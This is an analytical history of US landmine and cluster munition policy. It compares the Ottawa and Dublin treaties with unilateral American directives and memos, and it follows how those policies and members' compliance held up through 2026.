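The first was Korea. American and South Korean troops faced a million North Koreans, 27 miles from Seoul, and mines would slow an invasion while reinforcements arrived. Clinton said the mines harmed no civilians because they lay in a demilitarized zone without villages. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy* reports that James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded American forces in Korea, had "never counted on" the mines to make much difference and thought they could hinder an army that fights by moving quickly. The Pentagon cited war games but never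 released their assumptions, so outsiders could not check them. Clinton's description of the minefields was also incomplete. In 1999 the United States reported that it had attached metal washers to 670,000 mines meant for Korea, to make them detectable. Those mines were evidently in storage, and in a war soldiers would have laid them wherever the fighting required.

The second was about anti-tank mines. American "mixed systems" scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, and the small mines stop enemy soldiers from removing the large ones. Other armies fit their anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tries to move the mine. The treaty permits those devices but bans the small mines. Clinton complained that negotiators had written the exception to cover everyone's anti-tank mines except America's.

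Human Rights Watch called this a fallacy, because the treaty allows an anti-handling device only if it goes off when someone deliberately tampers with the mine. A passer-by can set off a separate anti-personnel mine without touching the anti-tank mine. But Human Rights Watch conceded that the treaty's members had not yet agreed on what counts as a deliberate act. Clinton had a fair complaint about how long the danger lasts, because the American mines destroyed themselves, while the treaty allows an anti-tank mine with an anti-handling device to stay live for years. His case on military need was weaker. According to the Army's own manual, troops usually break through minefields with machines or explosives, which small mines do little to stop.

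When asked whether it pained him to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq, Clinton said the United States was not in their company. He announced unilateral steps the same day. The United States would stop using even smart mines outside Korea by 2003, aim to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006, and raise its mine clearance spending by about a quarter. He said the programme would eliminate all anti-personnel mines from the American arsenal. This was true only because officials had begun calling the small mines in mixed systems "submunitions", although Army manuals still classed them as anti-personnel mines.

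### What the treaty forbids

On 3 December 1997 representatives of 121 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, two months after the ICBL and Williams won the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, faster than any major multilateral treaty before it, according to Human Rights Watch.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | US documents, 1992 to 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Never, in any circumstances | No dumb mines outside Korea from 1996, and no smart ones from 2003 |
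| Korea | No exception | Both kinds allowed until substitutes are ready, with 2006 as the aim |
| Small mines in mixed systems | Forbidden | Allowed, with no deadline |
| Production | Forbidden | No formal ban |
| Export | Forbidden | Suspended by law from 1992, ended by directive in 1997 |
| Stockpiles | Destroy within four years, keeping a few for training | Cap on the total; destroy dumb mines by 1999, except those for Korea and training |
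| Mines in the ground | Clear one's own territory within ten years, with extensions possible | Money and training for clearance abroad |
| Way out | Six months' notice, with no exit during a war | The president signs a new directive |

The Ottawa treaty's definition closed a loophole in the 1996 protocol, which covers mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. Campaigners feared that a government would exempt a mine by claiming that people were only its secondary target. The treaty omits "primarily". Leahy's 1993 bill had omitted it too, and its definition is nearly identical to the treaty's. The treaty's drafters did not necessarily copy the American definition, since both closely follow the CCW's original mine protocol of 1980.

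The treaty also forbids reservations, which are statements that exempt a government from particular articles when it joins. A government that wanted an exception like the one Clinton asked for would therefore have to stay out.

### The promise of 2006

Leahy's moratorium on mine use was due to begin in February 1999, and the Pentagon wanted it removed. On 15 May 1998 Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, wrote to Leahy that the United States would sign the treaty by 2006 "if we succeed in identifying and fielding suitable alternatives" to its anti-personnel mines and mixed systems. Clinton put the policy into Presidential Decision Directive 64, which remained classified, so the letter served as the public statement of the policy. In return, Leahy agreed to let the president waive the moratorium, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Humanitarian Demining*.

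With this promise, the government committed itself to signing for the first time and added the mixed systems to the search for alternatives. The Arms Control Association reported Leahy as saying that there was no longer any doubt the United States would sign, and that the only question was whether it would do so before 2006. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch (1998) also said that the debate was now about when to sign, not whether. His organization called the decision a step in the right direction and asked for an earlier date. It calculated that mines would claim another 200,000 victims if every country waited eight years.

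Both read the letter as campaigners read official texts, treating a conditional sentence as a commitment to make a later retreat embarrassing. But the condition mattered a great deal. In May 2000, Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch that 2003 was a "deadline", that 2006 was an "objective dependent on the on-going search for alternatives", and that there was no deadline for replacing mixed systems. The department that least wanted to sign was to find the alternatives, and its judgment of what was "suitable" would weigh heavily.

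Leahy's bargain was defensible in 1998 because the moratorium would have lasted only a year, while signing the treaty would have been permanent or nearly so. Still, he exchanged a law Congress had passed against using mines for a letter describing a classified directive that any later president could replace. George W. Bush replaced the policy in 2004 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, 2022).

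### Did the campaign cause the treaty?

Price gives the campaign most of the credit, and participants such as Williams tend to agree. Price's study shows convincingly how campaigners changed what officials had to argue about. But he wrote it within a year of the signing and studied only one campaign, which had succeeded, so he could not show whether similar campaigns fail when other conditions are missing. Three other conditions might account for the result.

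The military value of mines explains which states joined the treaty much better than it explains why mines were banned in the 1990s. Leahy granted that mines had marginal value for protecting a camp or slowing a larger force, but thought the injuries to an army's own soldiers outweighed it. Mines had been just as marginal in 1980, when governments agreed only to regulate them, and armies kept buying them. When the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution supporting the treaty in December 1999, the twenty states that abstained included India, Pakistan, Israel, Syria, Russia, China, South Korea and the United States. Finland and Turkey, each worried about a border, had not signed the treaty either. Belgium and Canada had no hostile neighbour, and the end of the Cold War had removed the main reason for Western European armies to plan minefields at home. A campaign of the same quality in 1983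 would probably have achieved less.

Canada took the lead when its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, set December 1997 as the date for signing a treaty. After four years of campaigning, a conference made up largely of governments that supported a ban had been unwilling to set one. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign, remembered silence in the hall when he announced the date. Her account is strong evidence of his importance, because she had reason to credit the campaign instead. But his plan depended on governments finding it embarrassing to stay away. The campaign had created that embarrassment and maintained it over the next year, while support for a binding treaty doubled.

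Diplomats discussed anti-personnel mines in three forums within about four years. The CCW limited their use, the Conference on Disarmament never agreed on a mandate, and the Ottawa Process, in which no government had a veto, banned them completely. The weapon and the campaigners were the same throughout, so the difference came from the voting rules and from who attended. Those two causes are hard to separate because a forum without a veto attracts governments that already agree. The lack of a veto also doesn't explain why more than a hundred governments wanted to use that forum.

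The administration had warned that a treaty without the major producers would do little good, but by 2000 that looked too pessimistic. Human Rights Watch counted sixteen producing countries, down from fifty-four, and about twenty million mines destroyed from stockpiles. As a leading member of the campaign, it had an interest in reporting success, but the fall in the number of producers would still be large if its count was somewhat generous.

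The campaign was probably necessary but clearly not enough by itself. Without it, landmines would not have been a public issue in 1993, and nothing would have held governments to their words in 1997. But the campaign also needed Axworthy, because the pro-ban governments would probably have gone on promising to reach an agreement as soon as possible without him, and under a consensus rule the United States could have kept its exceptions.

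American self-restraint did not weaken the case for a binding rule in these years, contrary to the theory of pre-emptive self-regulation. The export moratorium gave other governments something easy to copy, and Clinton's 1994 speech gave campaigners a sentence to quote back at him. American policy lost its influence over the text once treaty talks began in which no country had a veto. The 1995 laser protocol had adopted the Pentagon's definition almost word for word, but two years later at Oslo the American delegation could not get one exception. The self-restraint mattered more inside the United States, where the 1998 policy took the place of a law. Unlike the binding treaty that other countries signed in Ottawa, this policy was a directive that the next president was free to drop.

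## Cluster munitions, 2003 to 2011: two rival sets of rules

On 30 May 2008, delegates from 107 governments met in Dublin and adopted a treaty banning cluster munitions. Twenty days later the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, signed a memo that let American forces keep the weapons but limited how many of their bomblets could fail to explode. The United States then spent three years pressing for a binding CCW rule much weaker than the Dublin treaty. Campaigners who had always asked for binding rules had to decide whether to accept this one.

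### Bomblets and the dud rate

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters explosive bomblets over a wide area. Armies have used cluster munitions since the Second World War against spread-out targets such as tank columns and parked aircraft. They endanger civilians during an attack because the bomblets hit a wide area, and afterwards because some bomblets fail to explode and lie in fields and houses, where they can explode when touched.

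The dud rate is the share of bomblets that fail to explode. A strike that releases 10,000 bomblets leaves 100 duds if the rate is 1% and 1,000 if it is 10%. Even a low rate leaves many duds if the bombardment is large enough. American aircraft dropped at least 260 million bomblets on Laos between 1965 and 1973, according to The Monitor's *United States* (2010), a profile by the research arm of the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions. A 1% dud rate would have left at least 2.6 million duds.

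Dud rates in war are usually higher than in tests. Testers tend to fire munitions in good condition, at the intended height and speed, over hard open ground. In war, troops fire old stock in a hurry, and the bomblets fall into mud, snow or trees, which may cushion the impact too much to set off the fuse. Field figures can also be unreliable, because the people clearing the land often don't know how many bomblets an army fired. In 2004 the Pentagon gave Congress rates of 2% to 6% for most of its bomblets, all from tests, although its earlier documents had given much higher rates for the most common types.

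### Lebanon and the failure in Geneva

Human Rights Watch first asked for a global moratorium on cluster munitions at a CCW meeting in December 1999, according to The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*. In November 2003 the CCW's members adopted Protocol V, which covers clearing unexploded weapons after a war but does not prohibit any weapon. That month a group of NGOs launched the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), which also asked for a moratorium, to last until governments had solved the weapons' humanitarian problems.

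*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) is the fullest account of what followed. John Borrie, a UN researcher and former New Zealand disarmament official, took part in some of the events, and Norway paid for his book. In March 2006 he told a meeting of diplomats in London that the worst result of that year's CCW review conference would be a weak mandate to discuss cluster munitions, because it would tie them up in talks for years and let opponents accuse anyone who tried elsewhere of undermining the CCW. He compared the diplomats to Charlie Brown, who keeps trying to kick a football that Lucy always moves. He argued that they would have more leverage in Geneva if they let it be known that they were ready to work elsewhere.

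That summer Israel fought Hezbollah in southern Lebanon and used cluster munitions most heavily in the last days before the ceasefire. When CCW experts met in Geneva at the end of August, few delegations mentioned it. The CMC organized a lunchtime talk by Chris Clark, who directed the UN's mine clearance in southern Lebanon. He showed a packed room slides of bomblets lying in homes and hanging from trees. Borrie writes that until then, even the governments that wanted new rules had mostly wanted more reliable bomblets and a ban on using them in populated areas. Clark's evidence persuaded some of them that these measures would not be enough.

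At the review conference in November, Sweden presented a declaration by 25 states calling for a ban on cluster munitions that "pose serious humanitarian hazards". Britain had meanwhile agreed a weaker text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The conference adopted the weaker text, which provided for one more round of expert talks on how existing law applied to such weapons.

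This was the result Borrie had feared, but Norway had prepared for it. Its governing coalition had promised in 2005 to act on cluster munitions, and in June 2006 it had suspended Norway's use of them. As the conference ended, the foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would host a meeting to start work on a ban. The chief American delegate said Washington was disappointed, and the British ambassador later complained of having "the rug pulled from beneath us".

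### The Oslo Process

The CMC had not yet decided what it wanted banned. At a planning meeting in January 2007, Handicap International, Norwegian People's Aid and the British group Landmine Action wanted to call for a ban on all cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada thought governments would more readily support a ban on inaccurate and unreliable ones. They compromised by calling for a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". According to Borrie, nobody present seems to have liked the compromise much.

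The phrase was close to one Støre had used in November, and it soon became official. Forty-nine governments came to Oslo in February 2007, and all but three endorsed a declaration promising to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2008, using the campaigners' wording to state its aim. Norway's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, which implied that others did not. The declaration dropped "those", so it could be read as covering every cluster munition. Britain and some other European governments noticed the change, but Norway kept the ambiguity because it allowed both sides to sign.

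Sixty-eight states attended the next conference, in Lima in May, and 138 registered for the one in Vienna in December. Many had unexploded bomblets on their land but did not stockpile them, and some did not belong to the CCW. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed away from the process throughout.

In *The Role of Middle Power–NGO Coalitions in Global Policy* (2010), Matthew Bolton and Thomas Nash credit the treaty to a partnership between medium-sized states and NGOs. Nash had coordinated the CMC, so the conclusion is unsurprising, but Borrie's details support it. The Norwegian government paid for the landmine campaign to hire someone to work on cluster munitions, and its defence research institute wrote a technical report with Norwegian People's Aid. This closeness also had a drawback, because governments and NGOs that already agreed with each other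 set the terms of the process. Groves and Bromund called the process undemocratic in *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2011).

The drafting method mattered as much as the membership. In *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008), Borrie writes that the text discussed in Vienna first defined all cluster munitions as banned, then left blank spaces for exceptions. Governments that wanted to keep a weapon therefore had to persuade the conference that it was safe, whereas before, campaigners had to prove that it was harmful.

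### How Britain lost its exemptions

Britain had dropped cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and fired them in Iraq in 2003, and it was sceptical when it joined the Oslo Process. In 2006 its CCW ambassador had urged other states not to claim that existing law was inadequate. But just before the November conference Hilary Benn, the international development minister, wrote to cabinet colleagues questioning British policy, and the letter leaked to The Times.

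In January 2007 the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, accepted Norway's invitation in a letter insisting that Britain did not want a "parallel track" to the CCW. She underlined "not" and "parallel" in ink. Norway knew that Britain was coming partly to steer the outcome, but wanted it there anyway because its presence would make it harder for other NATO governments to call the initiative hostile to the alliance.

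By endorsing the Oslo declaration, Britain had to say which of its own cluster munitions caused unacceptable harm. In March 2007 the defence secretary, Des Browne, immediately withdrew the BL755 bomb and the M26 rocket. The government called these "dumb" because their bomblets could neither pick out a target nor destroy themselves if they failed. It kept the M85, an artillery bomblet with a self-destruct fuse, and the CRV7, a helicopter rocket that carries nine bomblets.

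The government showed campaigners what they had to disprove when it announced this distinction. If the M85 was acceptable because it destroyed itself, a field full of unexploded M85s would make it unacceptable by the government's own reasoning. Israel had fired the same bomblet into Lebanon. At the Oslo conference, Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid had already shown a short film in which the photographer John Rodsted walked through a Lebanese field and counted seven unexploded bomblets in a line. In Vienna she, a British bomb disposal expert and the Norwegian defence institute presented a detailed report on the bomblet. The M85 had failed about one time in a hundred in tests and about one in ten in Lebanon. In the worked example above, those rates would leave 100 and 1,000 duds.

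The case for exempting the CRV7 rocket also failed. The Ministry of Defence had earlier counted it as a cluster munition, then argued that nine bomblets were too few for it to be one. But helicopters usually fire several rockets at a time, and a full pod of nineteen holds 171 bomblets. British and several other delegates also cited the ICRC's description of cluster munitions as inaccurate and unreliable to argue that accurate and reliable ones should be exempt. The ICRC replied that it had been describing nearly all existing cluster munitions, not offering a test for exceptions.

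When the final negotiations opened in Dublin in May 2008, a group of retired British commanders publicly called for a ban. On 28 May, two days before states adopted the treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its remaining cluster munitions.

Margarita Petrova gives two reasons for this reversal in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016). The government had accepted an argument for banning some cluster munitions that turned out to apply to the rest, and it wanted credit for leading the way to a ban.

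By then the treaty had also become easier for Britain to accept. Britain and other American allies had won an exception for munitions whose sensors find individual targets, and protection for soldiers who fight alongside countries outside the treaty. But these concessions do not easily explain why Britain gave up the M85, which it had been defending five months earlier. The humanitarian case may not be enough to explain it either, since the American government accepted that case against landmines in 1994 and was still outside the landmine treaty in 2008. The British government changed its mind in fourteen months, probably because the conference was about to adopt a treaty whether Britain agreed or not.

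### What the Dublin treaty bans

The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons. The one exception for munitions with explosive bomblets requires them to pass five tests together:

- The munition contains fewer than ten bomblets.
- Each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each detects and attacks a single target.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails.
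- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The CRV7 would have met the criterion for the number of bomblets but not the one for weight. Germany's SMArt 155, a shell with two sensor-guided bomblets, meets all five criteria. None of them covers the dud rate, because experience with the M85 had shown that a rate measured in tests might be a poor guide to the rate in the field.

The most disputed part of the treaty was Article 21, which lets members take part in operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions, though members must also discourage them from doing so. The CMC sharply criticized the article because it leaves unclear how far a member may help. The article was also the main American success in the negotiations. The United States boycotted them, but it sent its views to more than 100 governments and warned its allies that the treaty could disrupt joint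 operations. The Monitor cites leaked American cables as evidence of this lobbying.

### The Gates memo

Gates signed his memo on 19 June 2008, and the Pentagon published it early in July. After 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, and nobody could waive the limit. Until then, a senior regional or functional commander could approve the use of munitions that exceeded it. The services would also start disposing of surplus stock within a year.

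The 1% limit was demanding in that it applied to real operations as well as tests, but it counted only duds that had armed. The State Department told British and Australian officials in *Q&A On New Dod Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008) that each service would check its own compliance. The Monitor calculated that only 3,099 of the 5.5 million cluster munitions the Pentagon had listed in 2004 might meet the standard. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008) emphasized that the military could go on using the rest for another decade.

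There is good evidence that officials meant the memo as an alternative to the treaty. According to the Defense Department's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008), Pentagon spokeswoman Almarah Belk described it as a "viable alternative" to the ban proposed in Dublin the month before, and the United States planned to use it in the CCW talks that had just begun. Fox News' *Pentagon to Change Cluster Bomb Policy Amid Pressure* attributed the change to international pressure. In December, when other governments were about to sign the treaty in Oslo, the State Department gave its embassies talking points citing the memo as proof that the United States shared the signatories' concerns (*Guidance on Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2008).

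But the 1% figure long predated the Oslo Process. In January 2001, before the CMC existed, Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered that bomblets approved for production from fiscal year 2005 should work at least 99% of the time. The duds left in Kosovo had prompted the order. The Pentagon also had its own reason to want fewer duds, since they injure US soldiers and slow their advance.

The June 2008 memo came out of a year-long review, which would have begun around the middle of 2007, before the Dublin conference but a few months after the Oslo declaration. In June 2007 the United States also dropped its opposition to negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW. The memo and the change of position in the CCW look like parts of one response to the Oslo process.

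Congress was also pressing the Pentagon. In February 2007, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy introduced a bill that would have imposed a 99% standard on American use without waiting ten years, and in December Congress banned exports of munitions that did not meet that standard. The memo may therefore have been meant to head off a law as well as a treaty. Nobody has published the drafts that would show how much each mattered. Most likely, the Pentagon took a standard it already had and, because of the treaty and Congress, applied it to the old stock and set a deadline.

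The State Department also warned that without cluster munitions, American forces might have to fire many more ordinary shells to do the same job, which could harm more civilians. That is plausible for an attack on a tank column in open country, but much less persuasive for southern Lebanon, where the bomblets ended up in village centres.

### The protocol of 2011

The CCW's members had agreed in November 2007 to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions while balancing military and humanitarian considerations. Borrie suspected a familiar tactic of moving an issue between forums, because governments in the Oslo Process would find it awkward to reject the CCW talks they had been asking for. The talks also gave American allies an alternative if the Oslo text became too strict. The talks nearly produced a protocol in late 2008, and by 2011 a draft was ready for the November review conference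 to adopt.

| | Dublin treaty, 2008 | Gates memo, 2008 | CCW draft, 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Binding rule | Unilateral policy | Binding rule |
| What it rules out | All cluster munitions, except those that pass five tests | After 2018, those with more than 1% duds | Those made before 1980 |
| What it allows | A few sensor-guided types | Until the end of 2018, any, with a senior commander's approval | Newer ones with 1% duds or fewer, or with a single safeguard |
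| Way out | Six months' notice, with no exit during a war | A later official signs a new memo | A year's notice, with no exit during a war |

The draft's supporters included the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, according to The Christian Century's *Humanitarian concerns stall cluster bomb accord*. France also worked for it, although it had joined the Dublin treaty. The United States argued that the states with most of the world's cluster munitions would never join the Dublin treaty, so a modest rule that bound them would protect more people than the stricter treaty. American diplomats said that CCW members outside the treaty held about 90% of the world's cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch replied that nobody could know this, because most of the owners had not disclosed their stocks.

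The opponents had made some effort to negotiate. Ireland's government told parliament that it had been willing to accept a protocol that was "compatible with and complementary to" the Dublin treaty (Oireachtas, 2012). In August 2011 Austria, Mexico and Norway offered a compromise text, stressing that it did not represent their national positions. The Arms Control Association reported that the conference never actively debated it.

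Twenty-nine states supported the first joint statement against the draft when the conference opened, according to Article 36's *Strong resistance to US-led effort to permit cluster bomb use*. Costa Rica's delegation said on 23 November that the text did not command consensus. According to the United Nations summary record, Ecuador's delegate objected that the organizers had treated some states as key players and others as unimportant. Campaigners lobbied delegates and gathered petition signatures from almost every country, and the president of the Red Cross said publicly that the draft would go back on standards already set.

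The draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions failed on 25 November 2011. Costa Rica spoke for some 50 states. *We are all Costa Ricans today* (Nash, 2011) puts the number at 50, while Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) and the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol* both put it at more than 50. Of the CCW's 119 members, 76 had joined the Dublin treaty, but not all of those spoke up. Britain, which had earlier shown some support for a protocol, said nothing in the official sessions. India's ambassador expressed disappointment.

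The consensus rule, which had blocked the campaigners' proposals for years, gave them this victory.

### Was it wise to refuse?

The draft's supporters could point to landmines. The CCW's weak 1996 mine protocol didn't prevent the Ottawa ban, and it still binds the United States, China and India, which never joined the ban. This precedent gives some reason to doubt that a weak rule on cluster munitions would have done damage in 2011.

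The mine protocol came before the ban, so campaigners were still free to ask for more. With cluster munitions, the strict treaty came first, and in 2011 governments were still deciding whether to join it. A new protocol would have let them show concern while accepting fewer restrictions, and would have let users of cluster munitions claim international legal approval for the newer ones. Members of the Dublin treaty would have stayed bound by it, but it would have been harder to present as a norm for everyone.

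The draft also offered little in return. It would have banned munitions made before 1980, but these were at least 31 years old, and armies would probably have scrapped many of them soon anyway. It would have allowed newer munitions with a single safeguard, including weapons much like the M85, whose safeguard had already failed in Lebanon. The Pentagon's own memo was stricter on this point.

So refusing the protocol was reasonable, but it had a drawback that campaigners tended to play down. It left the largest owners with no binding rule specific to the weapon, and the strictest limit on American use was a memo that the CMC had called hollow. The Pentagon reversed that limit in November 2017, before it took full effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. A protocol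 would at least have kept the United States from using its oldest stock. A draft that banned all cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1%, with no alternative safeguard, would have been much harder to reject.

The British and American governments both tried to set their own limits on cluster munitions instead of accepting a ban. Britain's list of acceptable weapons lasted fourteen months, because Britain had to defend it at a conference that could go ahead without British consent. The American memo came too late to influence that conference, and the United States could not get a weaker version of the memo's policy into law because enough states already had a stronger treaty. Neither government's policy prevented a binding rule, but a government that stayed outside the treaty was restrained only by its own policy.

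## What became of the treaties and the unilateral policies, 1999 to 2026

American presidents have issued six landmine policies since 1998 and replaced five of them. Of the 167 countries that have joined the Mine Ban Treaty, five have left. This comparison overstates the treaty's durability, since most of the countries that joined had little use for mines. A fairer test is what governments did with treaties and unilateral policies once these commitments became hard to keep.

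### American landmine policy followed the party in power

Clinton's conditional promise to sign the treaty by 2006 lasted less than six years. In the table below, the rows from 2014 to 2024 draw mainly on an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The last row summarizes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed for the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself.

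| Date | President | Main terms | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1998 | Clinton | Sign the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives | 5 years 9 months |
| February 2004 | George W. Bush | No plan to sign; give up long-lasting mines everywhere after 2010; keep self-destructing mines, with no limit on where | 10 years 4 months |
| June 2014 | Obama | No new mines, no use outside Korea, and work towards joining the treaty | 5 years 7 months |
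| January 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere in exceptional circumstances, if a senior regional commander approves | 2 years 5 months |
| June 2022 | Biden | Obama's limits again, and no transfers except for clearance work or destruction | 3 years 5 months |
| November and December 2024 | Biden | Two transfers of mines to Ukraine, as a "limited exception" to the 2022 policy | Not a new policy |
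| 2 December 2025 | Trump | Biden's policy rescinded; self-destructing mines allowed anywhere; a new policy to follow a 90-day review | Interim rules until Hegseth signs a new policy |

Every replacement came from a president of the other party, but none came at once. Bush took three years to drop Clinton's policy and Obama took more than five to drop Bush's. The delay has since been shrinking, to seventeen months under Biden and ten in Trump's second term. Old policies last into new presidencies because officials follow a directive until somebody signs another. Biden's officials started a review to undo the 2020 policy within months, but they kept applying that policy until the review was over, according to Roque, in *White House heads up review to 'roll back' US landmine policy*.

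The official case for mines barely changed between 2020 and 2025. In January 2020 the White House said that Obama's limits could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". Hegseth argued in his memo that mines stop an enemy from outflanking defenders, steer attackers towards places where American firepower can reach them, and do this with fewer soldiers. This is a reasonable argument for an outnumbered army defending a land border. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association replied that the United States faces no threat against which mines are useful on balance (*Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald). His reply is more convincing for the United States itself than for the allies it has promised to defend.

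The mines' age is another problem. The Stimson Center notes that American factories last made them in 1997, so nobody can be sure how many would still self-destruct on time. In the tests Clinton cited that year, one mine among thousands self-destructed late, but those mines were much newer.

The 2025 rules are looser than Biden's but in some respects stricter than the CCW's mine protocol. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. Commanders who authorize mines must tell Hegseth as soon as practicable. The memo also keeps the ban on "persistent" mines, which stay live indefinitely. Bush decided in 2004 to give them up, and each of his successors has kept to that decision, probably because no commander asked for them back.

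A treaty required other parts of the 2025 rules. The interim policy cites the CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996, which the United States ratified in 1999, as the source of its rules on detectable mines, minefield records and warnings to civilians. Campaigners had despised the protocol as too weak, but it is the one text on landmines that has bound the United States throughout the period, under five presidents. It allows the best available comparison of treaty rules with unilateral policy, because the country and the weapon are the same. Its survival is weaker evidence for the durability of treaties than it seems, because the protocol required little that the Pentagon did not already want.

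Hegseth's 90-day deadline passed on 2 March 2026. That day Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the looser landmine rules among the ways Hegseth had weakened the protection of civilians, but it mentioned no new policy. The department does not appear to have published one since. If it has not, the interim rules still apply, nine months after the deadline.

### A cluster munitions limit that never took effect

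The Pentagon dropped the Gates memo's 1% limit on duds in November 2017, thirteen months before it was due to take full effect. Under the 2017 replacement, the services keep their old stock until they have enough safer munitions, with no deadline for getting them.

Congress's 1% dud-rate limit on exports did not prevent transfers either, even though it was law. In July 2023 Biden used a presidential waiver to send Ukraine artillery shells that the Pentagon said had a dud rate of up to 2.35%. By October 2024 his administration had announced at least seven transfers, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*.

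The Pentagon then began buying new cluster munitions, signing a three-year contract with Israel in September 2025. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) points out that Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, the report it refers to, also found evidence that the United States intends to make the weapons itself again. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) records that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkish stocks. A Bulgarian company was to help deliver them, but Bulgaria is a party to the Dublin treaty, which forbids transfers, so the plan could result in the treaty's first violation.

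The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2015 on a resolution supporting the treaty. In December 2025 the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, and Russia cast the only other no vote. A background note from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) gives the result as 131 votes to 2, with 41 abstentions, while Handicap International reports 138 votes in favour.

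The Cluster Munition Coalition was largely right to call the Gates memo hollow. The memo gave the Pentagon nearly ten years to replace the old munitions, but the services did not do so.

### What members of the treaties did

The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaigns' research arm, publishes a yearly report on each weapon. Campaigners have an interest in showing that their treaties work, but these reports contain plenty of bad news, and no government collects comparable figures. The figures below come from the 2026 reports, as reported by Mines Action Canada and an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), except those for landmine stockpiles and producers, which come from the Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025).

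| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members in 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Members that have left | 5 | 1 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines, by 94 states | 1.49 million munitions with 179 million bomblets, by 42 states |
| Countries that make the weapon or have not ruled it out | 12 | 18 |
| Members that used it in the latest period | Ukraine | None confirmed |
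| Other states that used it | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other unexploded weapons | 1,063 |

Destroying stockpiles is the treaties' clearest success. No member of the cluster munitions treaty has any declared stock left to destroy. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, only Greece and Ukraine still hold mines past their four-year deadlines, which expired in 2008 and 2010 respectively. The United States set itself deadlines of 2006 for signing the landmine treaty and 2018 for the 1% limit, but abandoned both before they arrived.

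Clearing mined land has gone much worse than destroying stockpiles. The treaty allows ten years, with extensions. Of the 32 members that still had a deadline in 2025, 26 had been at work for twenty years or more. Burning a warehouse of mines is cheap, while searching fields for them is slow and needs foreign money. Treaty members kept their promises much better when doing so was cheap, and the same is true of governments and their own policies.

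Casualty figures are weak evidence of either treaty's effect, because casualties rise and fall with wars. *Understanding Landmines* (2020, since updated), an explainer by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, gives 165,724 recorded landmine casualties from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year. The 2025 total is almost a tenth above that average. Myanmar and Syria, neither of them a member, accounted for half of the 2025 total. The count also includes people hurt by shells and by improvised mines made by armed groups. Armed groups, which don't sign treaties, laid mines in a dozen countries in the latest period.

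The cluster munition figures are easier to interpret, because few groups outside governments have the weapon. Casualties more than tripled in 2025 to 1,063, and 946 of them came from attacks in Myanmar and Ukraine, neither of which belongs to the treaty. Global Issues' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that ten countries had used the weapon since the treaty came into being, none of them members.

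### Did the treaties cause the restraint?

If a treaty's members comply with it, that could mean that the treaty restrained them or that only governments already willing to give up the weapon joined.

Political scientists have tried to separate these explanations for other treaties. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments restricted them less often than governments that had not. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) used a statistical model that also accounted for why governments accept the rule, and most of the effect disappeared. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made a similar correction in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

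These methods depend on good data about why governments join. The results also don't transfer easily to landmines, because the Mine Ban Treaty, unlike the nuclear treaty, has no inspectors. A statistical study of landmines would have little change in conduct to measure, since most members had stopped using mines before they joined.

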